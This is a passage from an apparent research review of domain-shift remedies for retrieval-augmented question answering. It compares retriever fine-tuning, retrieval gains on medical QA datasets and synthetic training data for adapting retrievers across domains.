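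The diagnosis also suggested a remedy that made the system worse. For 29% of the generated questions in medicine, the model couldn't answer without passages and the retriever missed the answer, so the natural fix was to train the retriever on them. After that training, the retriever found the source passage for 34% of the questions instead of 48%, and the system's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 59.1%. Varshney and Yadav blame the training data, since many generated questions could have been about several passages.

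In the same study, datasets from the same domain, medicine, needed different remedies. Retrieval raised accuracy by 37 points on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research papers, and by 14 on BioASQ, but by less than 1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) also found that retrieval from textbooks did not significantly help a 4-billion-parameter model on MedQA, whereas further training on medical data did. Whether retrieval works seems to depend on whether the collection it searches contains the answers, which the four types of shift don't capture.

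Target examples help in another way when the task is unfamiliar. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model an unlabelled corpus and a few queries with relevant documents. The model infers what counts as relevant, writes instructions for generating training data, and revises them after checking trial output. The examples reveal a change in the retriever's rule for relevance, which can happen even when the query and corpus stay the same. For instance, someone looking for counterarguments needs different documents from someone looking for similar arguments.

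Retrievers trained on this data beat one trained on MS MARCO in all 23 comparisons, with relative gains of 32% on legal cases and 417% on a set of spatial reasoning questions. On a financial dataset, the retriever did worse than the MS MARCO one when its training data came from the unrevised instructions, and better when the data came from the revised instructions. Lyu and colleagues measured only retrieval, but *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports cases in which retrieval improved while the answers got worse.

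None of these studies sorts its targets into the four types and checks which remedy works best for each. In *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering*, Chowdhury and Chadha (2023) tested generated data on four datasets that differed in the amount of shift, not its type. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues from the definitions that remedies for covariate shift or concept shift alone can't deal with a combination of the two. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found that training the retriever and the answering model separately, together or in two phases improved answers about equally. They recommend choosing by how much computation each strategy needs and whether the training data say which passages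 are correct.

The nearest comparison of shift signals comes from text classification, where *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) uses several signals to pick the examples that matter most for adapting a model to newer documents. On computer science papers, using only the distance between old and new inputs cut the score from 49.8 to 23.0. On hospital notes, using only the model's uncertainty cut the score from 52.1 to 42.5. The reader's half of the generalizability test also relies on the model's uncertainty alone.

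A shift type assigned with one model may not hold for another either. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that changing the source of the documents affects retrievers very differently. Dua and colleagues assigned shift types using one retriever and one reader, so a team with newer models would have to rerun the test before using it to choose a remedy.
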